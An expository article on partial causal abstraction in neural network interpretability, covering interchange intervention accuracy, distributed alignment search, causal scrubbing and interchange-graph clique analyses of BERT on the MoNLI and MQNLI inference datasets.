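# Partial causal abstractions: explanations of neural networks that hold only for some inputs or variables

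## How causal abstraction is tested, and what makes an explanation partial

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, called activations, which the network computes from the previous layer by fixed arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training. Anyone who has the weights can follow every step of the arithmetic and still not know what procedure the network is carrying out. For example, a network that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, or it might do something that has no short description, and its answers would be the same either way.

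Causal abstraction is a theory of when a short, readable description of a network's procedure is true. The description is a small causal model. Researchers match its variables to parts of the network, change those parts, and check whether the output changes as the small model predicts. The theory began outside neural network research. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, considered cases such as an election, which one can describe voter by voter or by blocs of voters. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed the theory into a common framework for research on how networks work internally. In its exact form, the relation either holds or fails, and for trained networks on realistic tasks it mostly fails. Usually an explanation passes some of the tests, and researchers then have to work out how much of the explanation still holds.

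### Causal models and alignments

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from others. One causal model for adding three numbers has inputs X, Y and Z, an intermediate variable P with the rule P = X + Y, and an output S with the rule S = P + Z. We can intervene on P by discarding its rule, setting it to a value we choose, and then computing S. If Z is 8 and we set P to 100, S is 108 regardless of X and Y.

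A neural network also satisfies this definition. Its variables are the activations, its rules are the arithmetic between layers, and overwriting an activation during a run is an intervention. The network is the low-level model, and the small model proposed to explain it is the high-level model.

Comparing the high-level model with the network requires an alignment, which Geiger and colleagues define as having two components. The first assigns each high-level variable its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and puts the remaining network variables in a leftover group that corresponds to nothing. The second maps the states of each variable's group to values of that variable, so that one pattern of activations counts as P = 6 and another as P = 12. For the inputs and outputs, the way people use the network already fixes the map. For an intermediate variable, researchers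 build the map by running inputs through the network. Whatever state the group takes on the input (4, 2, 8) counts as P = 6, because P is 6 in the high-level model on that input. If two inputs put the group in the same state but give different values of P in the high-level model, no such map exists, and the alignment fails before anyone runs an intervention.

### One swap, worked through

The usual test is the interchange intervention, or swap, in which researchers run the network on a base input while setting one internal part to the value it takes on a source input. For example, the base might be (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 9, 7), and a researcher might suspect that some group of activations, G, plays the role of P.

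In the high-level model, P is 6 and the sum is 14 for the base input. For the source input, P is 12 and the sum is 19. The swap sets P to 12 in the base run and leaves Z at 8, so the predicted output is 20.

The researcher runs the network on the source input and records G, then runs it on the base input, overwriting G with the recorded state before the remaining layers run. The network passes only if it outputs 20, which is the right answer for neither input. An output of 14 would mean that overwriting G made no difference. An output of 19 would suggest that G carries everything the answer depends on, including Z. An output of 13 would be equally consistent with G holding only X (3 + 2 + 8) or only Z (4 + 2 + 7).

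Passing one test is weak evidence, because a different hypothesis can predict the same output. If G held Y + Z instead of X + Y, the swap would bring over 9 + 7 = 16, the network would add the base's X of 4, and the output would again be 20. An introduction to the method from the Stanford AI Lab uses a pair that distinguishes the two hypotheses. With base (1, 3, 5) and source (4, 5, 6), swapping X + Y gives 9 + 5 = 14, whereas swapping Y + Z would give 1 + 11 = 12. Reversing the base and source also makes a separate test. With (3, 9, 7) as the base and (4, 2, 8) as the source, the prediction is 6 + 7 = 13, and a network can pass in one direction and fail in the other.

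### The exact relation and the graded score

The exact relation is constructive abstraction. Write L for the network, H for the high-level model, and τ for the translation from network states to high-level values that the alignment supplies. Then H is a constructive abstraction of L under that alignment if

$$\tau(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))$$

for every input x and every intervention I ← i on the network that the alignment translates into an intervention on H. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result. On the right, one translates the input and the intervention first and then runs the small model. The two routes have to end in the same place.

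Because the condition covers every input and every such intervention, a single failed swap refutes it. If a network is small enough, researchers can check every swap. Geiger and colleagues built such a network by hand for a task called hierarchical equality, in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model computes whether the left pair matches, whether the right pair matches, and then whether those two answers agree. With three shapes and four slots there are 81 inputs, so swapping one intermediate variable gives 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping both variables from two different sources gives 531,441. Their accompanying code confirms that the network and the model agree in every case.

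Nobody expects that from a network trained on a complicated task, so researchers report a proportion. For a set of n inputs and one source per swap, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b}\sum_{s} \mathbf{1}\left[\,L(b \leftarrow s) = H(b \leftarrow s)\,\right]$$

Here L(b ← s) is the network's answer on base b after the swap from source s, H(b ← s) is the high-level model's answer after the corresponding swap, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. With k sources per swap, the sum runs over all of them and the divisor becomes n^(k + 1).

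The more general formula in *Causal Abstraction* averages over a probability distribution on interventions, which makes explicit that the score depends on how the input pairs are chosen. If the base and source were the same input in every pair, IIA would reduce to ordinary task accuracy. Because IIA is an average, an intermediate score does not show whether the failures are scattered or concentrated on a few inputs. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had earlier proposed a measure that uses the largest disagreement instead of the mean, so one bad swap is enough to produce a poor result.

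### Distributed alignment search

So far G has been a group of whole activations, but a network need not store a variable that way. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy case in which a true explanation fails for this reason alone. A network computes "p and q" from two inputs coded as 0 and 1. Its two hidden activations are, to two decimals, h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it answers true when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four combinations of inputs.

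Suppose h₁ stands for p and h₂ for q, the base input is (false, true), and the source input is (true, true). Setting p to true should change the answer to true. In the network, h₁ takes its source value of 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, but their total of 1.54 is below the threshold of 1.8. The swap fails because the alignment is wrong, even though the hypothesis about the procedure is correct. The hidden activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so undoing the rotation gives two coordinates that are exactly p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating again gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network answers true.

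Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation when nobody knows it in advance. For one high-level variable it goes as follows.

1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and take the vector of activations at a chosen layer from each run.
2. Multiply both vectors by the same rotation matrix R.
3. In the rotated base vector, replace k of the coordinates by the source's coordinates, and leave the rest alone.
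4. Multiply by the inverse of R, put the result back into the base run, and let the later layers finish.
5. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction for the same swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

DAS trains only R. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed, so DAS learns where a variable might be without training the network to represent one. If there are several high-level variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. The researcher still picks the layer and the number k by hand.

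On a network trained rather than handcrafted for hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues found rotations with an IIA of 1.00 for the high-level model that computes both relations. The best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and guessing gives about 0.5. These scores come from the data used to fit the rotation, which inflates them somewhat, but the gap between the two methods is large.

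Even a perfect score does not show what information the swapped coordinates contain. The same paper tested BERT, a language model, after further training on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The answer for each pair depends on whether one word entails the other (as "dog" entails "mammal") and on whether the sentence has a negation. A subspace aligned with the entailment relation scored 1.00. The researchers then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and could swap the identity of an individual word there, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore seemed to hold something closer to a record of the two words, from which the network could still work out the relation, than the relation itself. The corresponding attempt on the equality network scored about 0.5, as expected if that network stores the relation and discards the objects.

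### Four ways of being partial

An explanation can hold only at certain places in the network, only under certain interventions, only for some inputs, or only for some of the variables we might want to explain. A low score alone is not enough to determine which of these limits apply.

Test results also depend on the location tested, because the alignment is part of the claim. In the equality network, the best rotations for the two-relation model scored between 0.88 and 1.00 at the first layer, at most 0.67 at the second, and about 0.5 at the third. The network has most likely merged the two relations into its answer by then, leaving no separate left relation to swap. The lower scores at later layers do not count against the claim about the first layer. Language models have more locations to test, because they process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate vector for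 each token at each layer. In BERT, Geiger and colleagues tested only the vector of the special token used for classification, because a rotation matrix over all tokens at once would have been too large. Their result therefore applies only to that position, and a variable could also be present at others.

Restrictions on interventions have a longer history. Beckers and Halpern include in a causal model a set of allowed interventions, those that someone cares about or can carry out. In one of their examples, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either of two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only each group's total vote, which works as long as the allowed interventions are on the advertisements. If one could also fix voter 3's vote, it would be unclear what group-level intervention that corresponds to.

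Their example from physics is more instructive because the abstraction fails in it. At the low level, an object has a velocity v, a height h and a mass m; at the high level, it has only a kinetic energy, ½mv², and a potential energy, 9.81mh. If an intervention sets only the mass, every combination of energies is still possible, given a suitable velocity and height, so the rule that translates interventions maps this one to no intervention at the high level. But setting the mass can change the energies. When velocity and height are both 1, for example, the energies are 0.5m and 9.81m. The energy model is therefore not an abstraction if interventions may set the mass alone. If the only interventions allowed are those that set all three quantities together, it becomes one, with no change to either model.

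Restricting what an explanation must cover is risky because each restriction removes a way in which the explanation could have failed. Beckers and Halpern show that, under an older and looser definition, two completely unrelated models count as abstractions of each other if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and only one background condition has nonzero probability.

Swap tests on neural networks have a restriction of this kind built in. A layer's activations are real numbers and could in principle take infinitely many values, but a swap only inserts values that came from running some input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) therefore defines interchange abstraction as constructive abstraction restricted to states that the network's own inputs produce. When a test swaps several parts at once, each part may take its state from a different input, so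 the combination can be one that no single input would produce. The restriction is needed because the map from activations to values of P is defined only for states that some input has produced, so any other state has no high-level value to compare with. A network can thus pass every swap and still behave in ways the explanation does not predict when someone sets its activations to values that no input produces.

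That leaves inputs and variables, which are easy to confuse, since in both cases the explanation covers less than everything. Suppose that a network adds three numbers by way of P when all of them are small and in some other way when they are not. Swaps between two small-number inputs pass, and many of the others fail. Then the statement "this network computes P = X + Y on the way to its answer" is false, because it was about all inputs and there are counterexamples. A narrower statement, about the region of small numbers, is true, provided that base and source both come from that region. (Three-number addition in the language model GPT-2 small is a case that researchers have examined in this way.)

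Leaving out a variable is different, and a model that does so can be exact. The operation is marginalisation: remove a variable and connect whatever fed into it directly to whatever it fed. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden units,

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),$$

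where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and its output is (a + b + c)/2. Now drop c. In the smaller model the output is (a + b + x₁ + x₂)/2, and for positive inputs this is the same number. It also remains the same after any swap of a or b, because the network goes on computing c from the base input while the swap takes place. The smaller model makes no prediction about what would happen if someone changed c, and every prediction that it does make is correct. The leftover group in an alignment works in just this way, and Beckers and Halpern's original definition of constructive abstraction already had one.

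In practice, a smaller causal model can also succeed where a larger one does not. At layer 7 of BERT, the best alignment scored 0.67 for a causal model with both negation and entailment, and 0.91 for one with entailment alone. At layer 9, both scored 1.00.

A causal model can be true and still explain very little if too many of its variables are removed. With no intermediate variables, it has only inputs and an output. It is then an exact abstraction of any network that gets the answers right, but it doesn't explain how the network gets them. A model with few variables still applies to every input, and for any base and any source it predicts the result of each swap it covers. An explanation that holds only on a region makes no predictions outside that region, however many variables it has, and using it requires first knowing which inputs belong there.

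## What an intermediate accuracy score means

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.7 means that the network gave the predicted output after 70 percent of the swaps tried. The score doesn't show where the failures lie. If most swaps in a task should leave the answer unchanged, even a part of the network unrelated to the proposed variable could score 0.7. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) write that a score near 1 suggests the hypothesis may already be adequate, while a score at chance suggests the alignment is uninformative. They take anything in between as a reason to investigate further.

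Papers also define success differently. Li and colleagues count a pair of inputs as a success only if the swap gives the predicted result for every variable in the high-level model. *PLOT* (2026), which presents a method for finding where a network stores a variable, scores each variable separately, and its criterion for when two outputs agree depends on the task. If each of two variables passes on 84 percent of pairs, both could pass on anywhere from 68 to 84 percent of them.

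### Average error and worst error

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) starts from the view that high-level models in science are generally only approximately right. Its running example is the climate of the equatorial Pacific. The low-level model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points on a grid. The high-level model has one variable for wind and one for temperature, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. Earlier researchers had learned such a model from data, and its predictions were close to the actual outcomes but not exact.

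Where the exact relation requires running and then translating to give the same result as translating and then running, Beckers and colleagues measure a distance d between the two results and take the largest distance that occurs:

$$d_{\text{worst}}(L,H)=\max_{x,\,i}\; d\big(\tau(L_{I\leftarrow i}(x)),\; H_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))\big)$$

If the distance d between the high-level model H and the low-level model L is no more than some tolerance α, then H is an approximate abstraction of L within α. When α is zero, the abstraction is exact. Researchers choose d based on what they care about, and can give a weight of zero to variables that don't matter for their purpose.

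When there is a probability for each input or background condition x, Beckers and colleagues average over x and keep the maximum over interventions:

$$d_{\text{exp}}(L,H)=\max_{i}\;\sum_{x}\Pr(x)\; d\big(\tau(L_{I\leftarrow i}(x)),\; H_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))\big)$$

Beckers and colleagues then argue that even this can be too demanding, because an abstraction is often meant to leave out rare low-level cases. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, is an example if we take it to refer only to equilibrium states. Another is setting the temperature of a room to 70°F. In principle, one could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F, but nobody who adjusts a heater means this. They therefore add a probability distribution over the low-level ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, and average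 over those too.

The measure of Beckers and colleagues still takes a maximum over high-level interventions, which IIA does not. For example, suppose the network that adds three numbers X, Y and Z, perhaps by first computing P = X + Y, takes numbers from 1 to 10. Setting P to 20 is a single high-level intervention, and it requires a source with X = Y = 10, which is one source in a hundred. If nearly every such swap fails and all others pass, IIA is about 0.99, but the measure of Beckers and colleagues, with a distance of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, is close to 1, the worst possible value.

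Geiger and colleagues treat the worst case and the average as settings of one general scheme. It has three ingredients:

- a function that compares the translated state of the network with the state of the high-level model;
- a probability distribution over interventions;
- a statistic that reduces all the comparisons to one number.

IIA is the special case that scores each comparison 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, then takes the mean. It ignores the size of an error, so if the adding network should output 20, an answer of 21 counts the same as an answer of 50.

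A calculation by Geiger and colleagues shows how much the choice of statistic matters. They compare the last digit of the sum of two numbers with the sum of the two numbers' last digits. These differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations, so the average error is 4.5. The rate of exact agreement is 0.55, and the largest error is 10. All three figures are correct, but someone who saw only the 0.55 might not guess that the failures all have the same cause, the missing carry.

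Claiming that an explanation holds on a region means choosing a distribution over interventions that gives every swap outside the region a probability of zero. Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of distribution open. They suggest that, for safety reasons, one might need a perfectly faithful explanation on some kinds of input and care less about the others.

### One score, many possible regions

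If nobody has chosen a region in advance, a researcher can't infer its size from the score. The interchange graph shows why. Its nodes are the inputs, and an edge joins two inputs if the swaps between them pass in both directions. A consistent set, in which every pair passes, is a clique in this graph.

The graph's density is the share of pairs that have an edge. It is a little stricter than IIA, because a failure in either direction removes the edge. A density of 0.50 is compatible with an IIA between 0.50 and 0.75 on the same pairs.

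A higher density does not guarantee a larger consistent set. With 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 pairs. If the inputs split into two consistent sets of 500, and every swap between the sets fails, there are 249,500 edges and the density is about 0.50. The explanation then holds exactly on either half of the inputs. If the inputs instead split into five groups of 200, and pairs pass only when they come from different groups, there are 400,000 edges and the density is about 0.80. But a consistent set can then have only one member from each group, so the largest has five inputs.

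The second arrangement is known as a Turán graph. Pál Turán proved that no graph of its size can have more edges without containing a clique of six. Even a slightly higher density would therefore guarantee only a consistent set of six inputs.

| Arrangement of 1,000 inputs | Density | Largest consistent set |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of 500; pairs pass only within a set | 0.50 | 500 |
| One set of 836; all other pairs fail | 0.70 | 836 |
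| Four groups of 250; pairs pass only across groups | 0.75 | 4 |
| Five groups of 200; pairs pass only across groups | 0.80 | 5 |
| Fifty groups of 20; pairs pass only across groups | 0.98 | 50 |

With a density of exactly 0.70, the largest consistent set could have as few as 4 inputs or as many as 836. As a rule of thumb for the upper end, the density is about f² if an explanation holds on a fraction f of the inputs and every other pair fails. A density of 0.70 would then mean that the explanation covers about 84 percent of the inputs.

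The low end of the range is a logical possibility, not a finding about any trained network. Inputs that swap well with everything except their own kind would be a strange thing to discover, since one would expect similar inputs to be the easiest to interchange. Still, the score alone can't rule it out, and to find the region one has to look at which pairs pass. (Researchers first did this for a version of BERT that compares sentences.)

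The same caution applies when the search itself allows a few failures. Li and colleagues accept a set of inputs if more than 98 percent of its pairs pass, both to save computation and because a few failed swaps could otherwise split a large, coherent region into trivial pieces. That seems reasonable in practice, but fifty groups of 20 would also clear the threshold if every pair within a group failed and every pair across groups passed.

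### Swaps that should change nothing

The score also depends on which input pairs the researcher tests. In an informative pair, the high-level model predicts that the swap changes the output. For the adding network, the earlier swap from (3, 9, 7) into (4, 2, 8) is informative, because the answer should go from 14 to 20. If the source is (1, 5, 3) instead, the answer should stay at 14, because P is 6 in both inputs. This second test counts as a pass even if the researcher has picked activations that the network ignores.

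How often this happens depends on the task. In the hierarchical equality task, the left pair of shapes matches in 27 of the 81 inputs and differs in the other 54. Swapping the left relation should change the answer only when the base and source differ in that relation. They agree in 27² + 54² = 3,645 of the 6,561 combinations, so a swap that does nothing has an IIA of 0.56 if the network solves the task. In three-number addition with numbers from 1 to 10, two random inputs have the same P 6.7 percent of the time, so a swap that does nothing has an IIA of 0.067.

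An IIA of 0.7 therefore means different things on the two tasks. Write u for the share of uninformative pairs, and a_u and a_i for the pass rates on uninformative and informative pairs. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = u\,a_u + (1-u)\,a_i$$

If all the uninformative pairs pass, a score of 0.7 means the pass rate on informative pairs is about 0.68 for addition but only 0.33 for hierarchical equality.

Uninformative pairs can also produce a large consistent set when the swapped activations play no role. In the equality task, the left relation has the same value for all 54 inputs with an unmatched left pair. A swap that does nothing passes in both directions for every pair of these inputs, so these two thirds of the inputs form a consistent set. A consistent set is evidence for an explanation only if it contains enough informative pairs to make a do-nothing swap fail often. Consistent sets can also arise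 by chance, even in random networks.

The uninformative pairs are still worth keeping because they detect activations that carry the wrong information. Suppose the chosen activations hold X alone instead of X + Y. Swapping them from (1, 5, 3) into (4, 2, 8) gives 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 instead of the expected 14, so the test fails. Informative pairs are needed to detect activations that carry no information. Reporting the two pass rates separately, next to the score of a do-nothing swap on the same pairs, shows the results of both checks.

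Another useful control is to replace the network's entire state. The network then gives its answer for the source input, and on the equality task that answer also matches the prediction in 56 percent of cases.

Recent benchmarks partly address this problem by fixing the pairs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods that covers four tasks and five models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used MIB, explains that the benchmark supplies the counterfactual inputs and fixes which original input each one is paired with, so that evaluation is consistent. Methods can then be compared on the same swaps, but a different set of pairs could still give different scores.

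Pairs matter for training an alignment as well as for testing it, though perhaps less than one might expect. A set of counterfactual examples supplies both a deliberate pairing of bases with sources and the correct answer for each pair. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) varied the pairing and the answers independently for one variable in a multiple-choice task, using a small Gemma model, and found that the pairing alone helped little. The method it proposes works without curated pairs or a high-level model to run. At its best layer, it still matched or beat distributed alignment search (DAS) in all but two of the comparisons, and trailed by about a point in those. This result is about how to find an alignment, and the choice of test pairs remains just as important because the comparison itself relies on the benchmark's scores.

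### Causal scrubbing

One way to limit the freedom in choosing swaps is to let the hypothesis determine them. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats a hypothesis as a list of the swaps that would be illegitimate, then makes as many of the remaining swaps as it can.

For the adding network, the hypothesis might be that the answer depends only on two groups of activations, one holding P and the other holding Z. Causal scrubbing on the input (4, 2, 8) would go as follows.

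1. For the group that holds P, pick a random input from the dataset with P = 6, such as (1, 5, 3), and use the state that the group takes on it.
2. For the group that holds Z, pick a random input with Z = 8, such as (9, 1, 8).
3. For everything that the hypothesis calls unimportant, use the activations from a random input.
4. Apply the same rule to whatever feeds into the important groups, working back to the inputs.
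5. Repeat for many starting inputs, and compare the network's average performance with its average performance when nobody interferes.

If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay about the same. According to the hypothesis, every replacement leaves the answer at 14, so no swap is informative in the sense above. The method can still reveal an error in the hypothesis. If the network actually gets X + Y from activations that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, the answers go wrong, because those activations now come from a random input.

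Redwood Research replaces a component's activations with activations from other inputs, rather than zeros or averages, because calling a component unimportant usually means only that it carries no information relevant to the task. The network may still depend on the component's activations having their usual range. Zeros would disturb that range and test a different claim. Activations from a random input keep that range and remove only the connection with the current input.

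Causal scrubbing can also pass a hypothesis that explains nothing. If every variable in the hypothesis is a full copy of the input, no real replacements are possible, so the hypothesis passes automatically. Redwood Research suggests starting from broad claims of this kind and making them more specific while watching the score. Causal scrubbing also compares average losses, so it detects no change when the loss rises on half the inputs and falls by the same amount on the other half. Errors can't cancel in IIA because it marks each swap right or wrong before averaging. Neither method shows which inputs are responsible for an intermediate score, and in both the researcher still chooses the dataset.

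### One counterexample or a rate of success

On a strict view, any score below 1 refutes a claim about all inputs, since at least one swap failed. Each failure means that something in the network made a difference that the high-level model leaves out, and researchers who report 0.98 without examining the failures will not learn what it was. If the failing two percent are the inputs that matter most for safety, the high average is not reassuring. When an explanation fails, the strict view still allows a narrower claim, which may have no counterexamples.

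Researchers can refute such a claim by testing it, but they can almost never establish it. For a language model, they can test only a sample of the swaps. If 1,000 random swaps all pass, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, which is itself a graded conclusion.

One argument for the graded view comes from other sciences. Beckers and colleagues point out that Boyle's insight about gases was extremely useful, even though no real gas obeys the ideal gas law exactly. If we rejected every explanation that has a counterexample, we would have to reject that law too. Swaps can also fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation, since a network may get some sums wrong even without interference. Li and colleagues therefore test only on inputs that the network answers correctly. This removes the plain errors, but a swap can still push a network that was barely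 right into a wrong answer.

The graded view makes a convincing case for tolerating error, but the comparison with the gas law supports it less than it may seem to. Physicists can define equilibrium without mentioning the law, so they know which cases they have set aside, and an engineer can check whether a gas has settled before using the law. An IIA of 0.7 means that the explanation fails on 30 percent of the swaps, but it doesn't show what those swaps have in common. Until researchers find out where the failures come from, someone who wants to apply the explanation to a new input can't check beforehand whether it will hold.

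## Natural language inference in BERT: the largest set of examples on which a hypothesis holds

The researchers who first ran swap tests on BERT studied natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a second sentence and decides whether the second follows from the first. Their tests succeeded only partly. They looked for the largest set of inputs within which every swap passes, rather than reporting an average, and claimed their explanation only for that set.

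### One noun and a "not"

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, built Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a dataset of 2,678 examples. Each example is a pair of sentences that differ only in one noun, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. For example, they changed "The three children are not holding plants" to "The three children are not holding flowers". These two sentences give two examples, one in each order. The first order is an entailment, because children who are not holding plants are not holding flowers either. The reverse order is neutral, because children who are not holding flowers may or may not be holding some other plant. Deleting "not" from both sentences swaps the two labels. The word "not" governs the changed noun in 1,202 of the examples.

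A very short algorithm, which the paper calls INFER, solves the whole dataset:

1. Work out which of the two nouns is more general, and store the result in a variable called *lexrel*.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse that relation.
3. Give the result as the answer.

Read as a causal model, INFER has one intermediate variable, *lexrel*.

Test results gave some reason to expect a trained network to have such a variable. After training on a general inference dataset, BERT correctly answered 94.4 percent of the examples without "not" but only 2.2 percent of those with it, as if it ignored the negation. Geiger and colleagues then trained it further on some of the negated examples and tested it on negated examples with different nouns, and it got 90.0 percent right. It could not have done this by memorising which noun pairs go with which answer under negation, but the score doesn't show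 how it did.

### Seven million swaps at one location

Geiger and colleagues looked for *lexrel* in the vectors of three tokens (the premise's noun, the second sentence's noun, and the special token used for classification) at each of BERT's 12 layers, 36 locations in total. They first trained probes, small classifiers that predict a variable's value from a vector. The probes could predict *lexrel* at all but two locations. This did little to narrow the search, and it didn't show whether BERT uses the information at any of them.

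Moving a vector from one example (the source) to another (the base) tests whether the network uses the information in that vector. Suppose both sentences of the base contain "not", and the premise has "trees" where the second sentence has the more specific "elms", so the answer is entailment. The source has "pugs" in the premise and the more general "dogs" in the second sentence. If the chosen vector holds *lexrel*, the relation between the two nouns, moving it from source to base should change the answer to neutral. If the answer stays the same, the network must be getting the relation from somewhere else.

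Testing every ordered pair of examples at all 36 locations would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so the researchers first tried random swaps at each location. They then ran all roughly 7 million swaps at the most promising location, layer 3 above the second sentence's noun.

The interchange graph first appears in the paper's appendix. A set of examples on which BERT behaves exactly like INFER is a clique in this graph. The researchers searched for cliques greedily. They first deleted the examples with the fewest informative edges, up to a cut-off that they varied, and then the examples with the fewest edges of any kind until only a clique remained. They found four large cliques, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, which have no examples in common and together cover about 9 percent of the dataset.

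Geiger and colleagues required each set to contain both values of *lexrel*, since otherwise no swap within it should change an answer. Each value occurs in exactly half of the examples, because every pair of sentences appears in both orders. Without the requirement, a vector that BERT ignores could have produced a clique of up to 1,339 examples and looked far better than the location they found.

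They also compared their result with chance. If a swap randomised the answer, and each pair of examples had a 50 percent chance of an edge, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. The 50 percent figure is an overestimate, because an edge requires swaps in both directions to succeed, which would happen by chance only 25 percent of the time. But the comparison rules out little besides noise, because swaps in a trained network don't succeed or fail independently, since examples with similar words have similar vectors.

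The clique of 98 examples draws on only 13 of the dataset's 69 nouns, which a random sample of that size would be very unlikely to do. The researchers take this as a sign that the set reflects a coherent range of meanings. It may also be a sign that the vector stores a word rather than a relation between words. Suppose the vector held only the second sentence's noun, and take two examples without "not", one going from "elms" to "trees" and the other from "trees" to "oaks". Moving "oaks" into the first gives "elms" and "oaks", which is neutral. Moving "trees" into the second gives "trees" and "trees", which is an entailment. INFER predicts both results, so within one family of nouns, storing a word can produce the same results as storing a relation. This can't easily account for a set that spans 13 nouns, because moving "trees" into a pair with "pugs" should break the entailment. But the later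 DAS experiment found word identities inside BERT's entailment subspace, which makes this explanation hard to dismiss.

Geiger and colleagues use "partially embed" in the title because the evidence covers only these subsets. They write that BERT "at least partially" embeds the theory, and they give reasons why the true extent could be larger. They had fully tested only one location. BERT might store *lexrel* in different places for different inputs, or in only part of a vector, which DAS later made testable. A greedy search can also miss larger cliques. Finding four sets instead of one is less favourable to the hypothesis. Some swaps between the set of 98 and the set of 63 must have failed, because otherwise the two would have formed a single set of 161. The vectors for "more general" in the two sets are therefore not fully interchangeable, although INFER treats them as the same value.

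### MQNLI and the tree of comparisons

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to a much harder dataset, Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI). Each example is a pair of sentences labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. The sentences come from templates that mix quantifiers, adjectives, adverbs and negation, as in "every silly professor sells not every book". The correct labels come from an algorithm based on natural logic, a system for reasoning directly on the words of a sentence. The algorithm compares aligned words in the two sentences, combines the results to compare phrases, and continues up a tree until it has compared the whole sentences.

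The researchers used the hardest split of the data, whose training set contains only the minimum a simple symbolic model would need to solve the rest. BERT reached 88.5 percent on the test set. A BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word in both directions, reached 46.3 percent, although it had scored 99.4 percent on the training examples. BERT without its usual pretraining on general text reached only about 49 percent. The researchers therefore asked whether BERT succeeds because it has built something like the tree.

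They tested each of 13 nodes in the tree separately, using a high-level model that keeps only the comparison at that node and computes the answer from it and the remaining words. In a simplified example, the base has "some happy baker" in the premise and "no baker" in the second sentence, which is a contradiction. Here the premise has the narrower noun phrase ("happy baker" rather than "baker"). In the source, the premise has "happy person" and the second sentence has "happy baker", so the premise has the broader phrase. Moving the source's comparison into the base should change the answer to neutral, which is the answer for a broad phrase followed by a narrow one, as in "some baker" and "no happy baker".

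For each node, the test went as follows.

1. Take 1,000 examples that the network answers correctly.
2. Choose a location from a restricted list, mostly above the words that the node compares and above the special tokens.
3. Run the swap for all 1,000,000 ordered pairs of examples.
4. In the resulting interchange graph, find the largest clique that contains at least one informative pair (the paper calls such pairs "impactful").
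5. Repeat for the other locations, and keep the best result.

Geiger and colleagues give two reasons for this measure. First, the abstraction relation holds in full on a clique, whereas a count of all successful swaps has no such theoretical meaning. Second, if an informative pair passes, the network must use the variable at least once.

| Comparison kept in the high-level model | Largest set for BERT (of 1,000) | Largest set for the BiLSTM (of 1,000) |
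|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | 383 | 7 |
| Negation | 214 | 7 |
| Object adjective | 141 | 9 |
| Subject quantifier | 131 | 7 |
| Negation phrase | 118 | 9 |
| Verb | 114 | 4 |
| Verb phrase | 114 | 4 |
| Object noun | 88 | 7 |
| Adverb | 79 | 14 |
| Object quantifier | 73 | 9 |
| Subject adjective | 67 | 25 |
| Subject noun phrase | 67 | 10 |
| Subject noun | 55 | 12 |

BERT's set is larger than the BiLSTM's in every row. The BiLSTM column serves as a control, showing that the procedure doesn't produce large sets for every network trained on these sentences. However, each of the 13 rows comes from its own high-level model, often at its own location, and the sets in different rows need not share any examples. The table therefore doesn't identify any group of sentences on which BERT carries out all of the comparisons in the tree. The paper claims only that BERT "partially realizes" the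 structure.

### The object noun phrase

The best result, a set of 383 examples, comes from the vector at layer 4 above the adjective of the premise's object. According to Geiger and colleagues, on these examples BERT has by layer 4 combined the object's adjective and noun from each of the two sentences into a vector that represents how the two phrases relate. Later layers then combine that vector with the rest of the input to produce the answer. Geiger and colleagues state that this analysis is valid only on this subset.

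The claim is strong, but it covers only swaps within the set, which make up about 15 percent of the million that the researchers ran at that location. Some of the other 85 percent also passed, but they don't contribute to the result. The result also can't be used to predict what happens when someone inserts a vector from an example outside the set into an example from the set.

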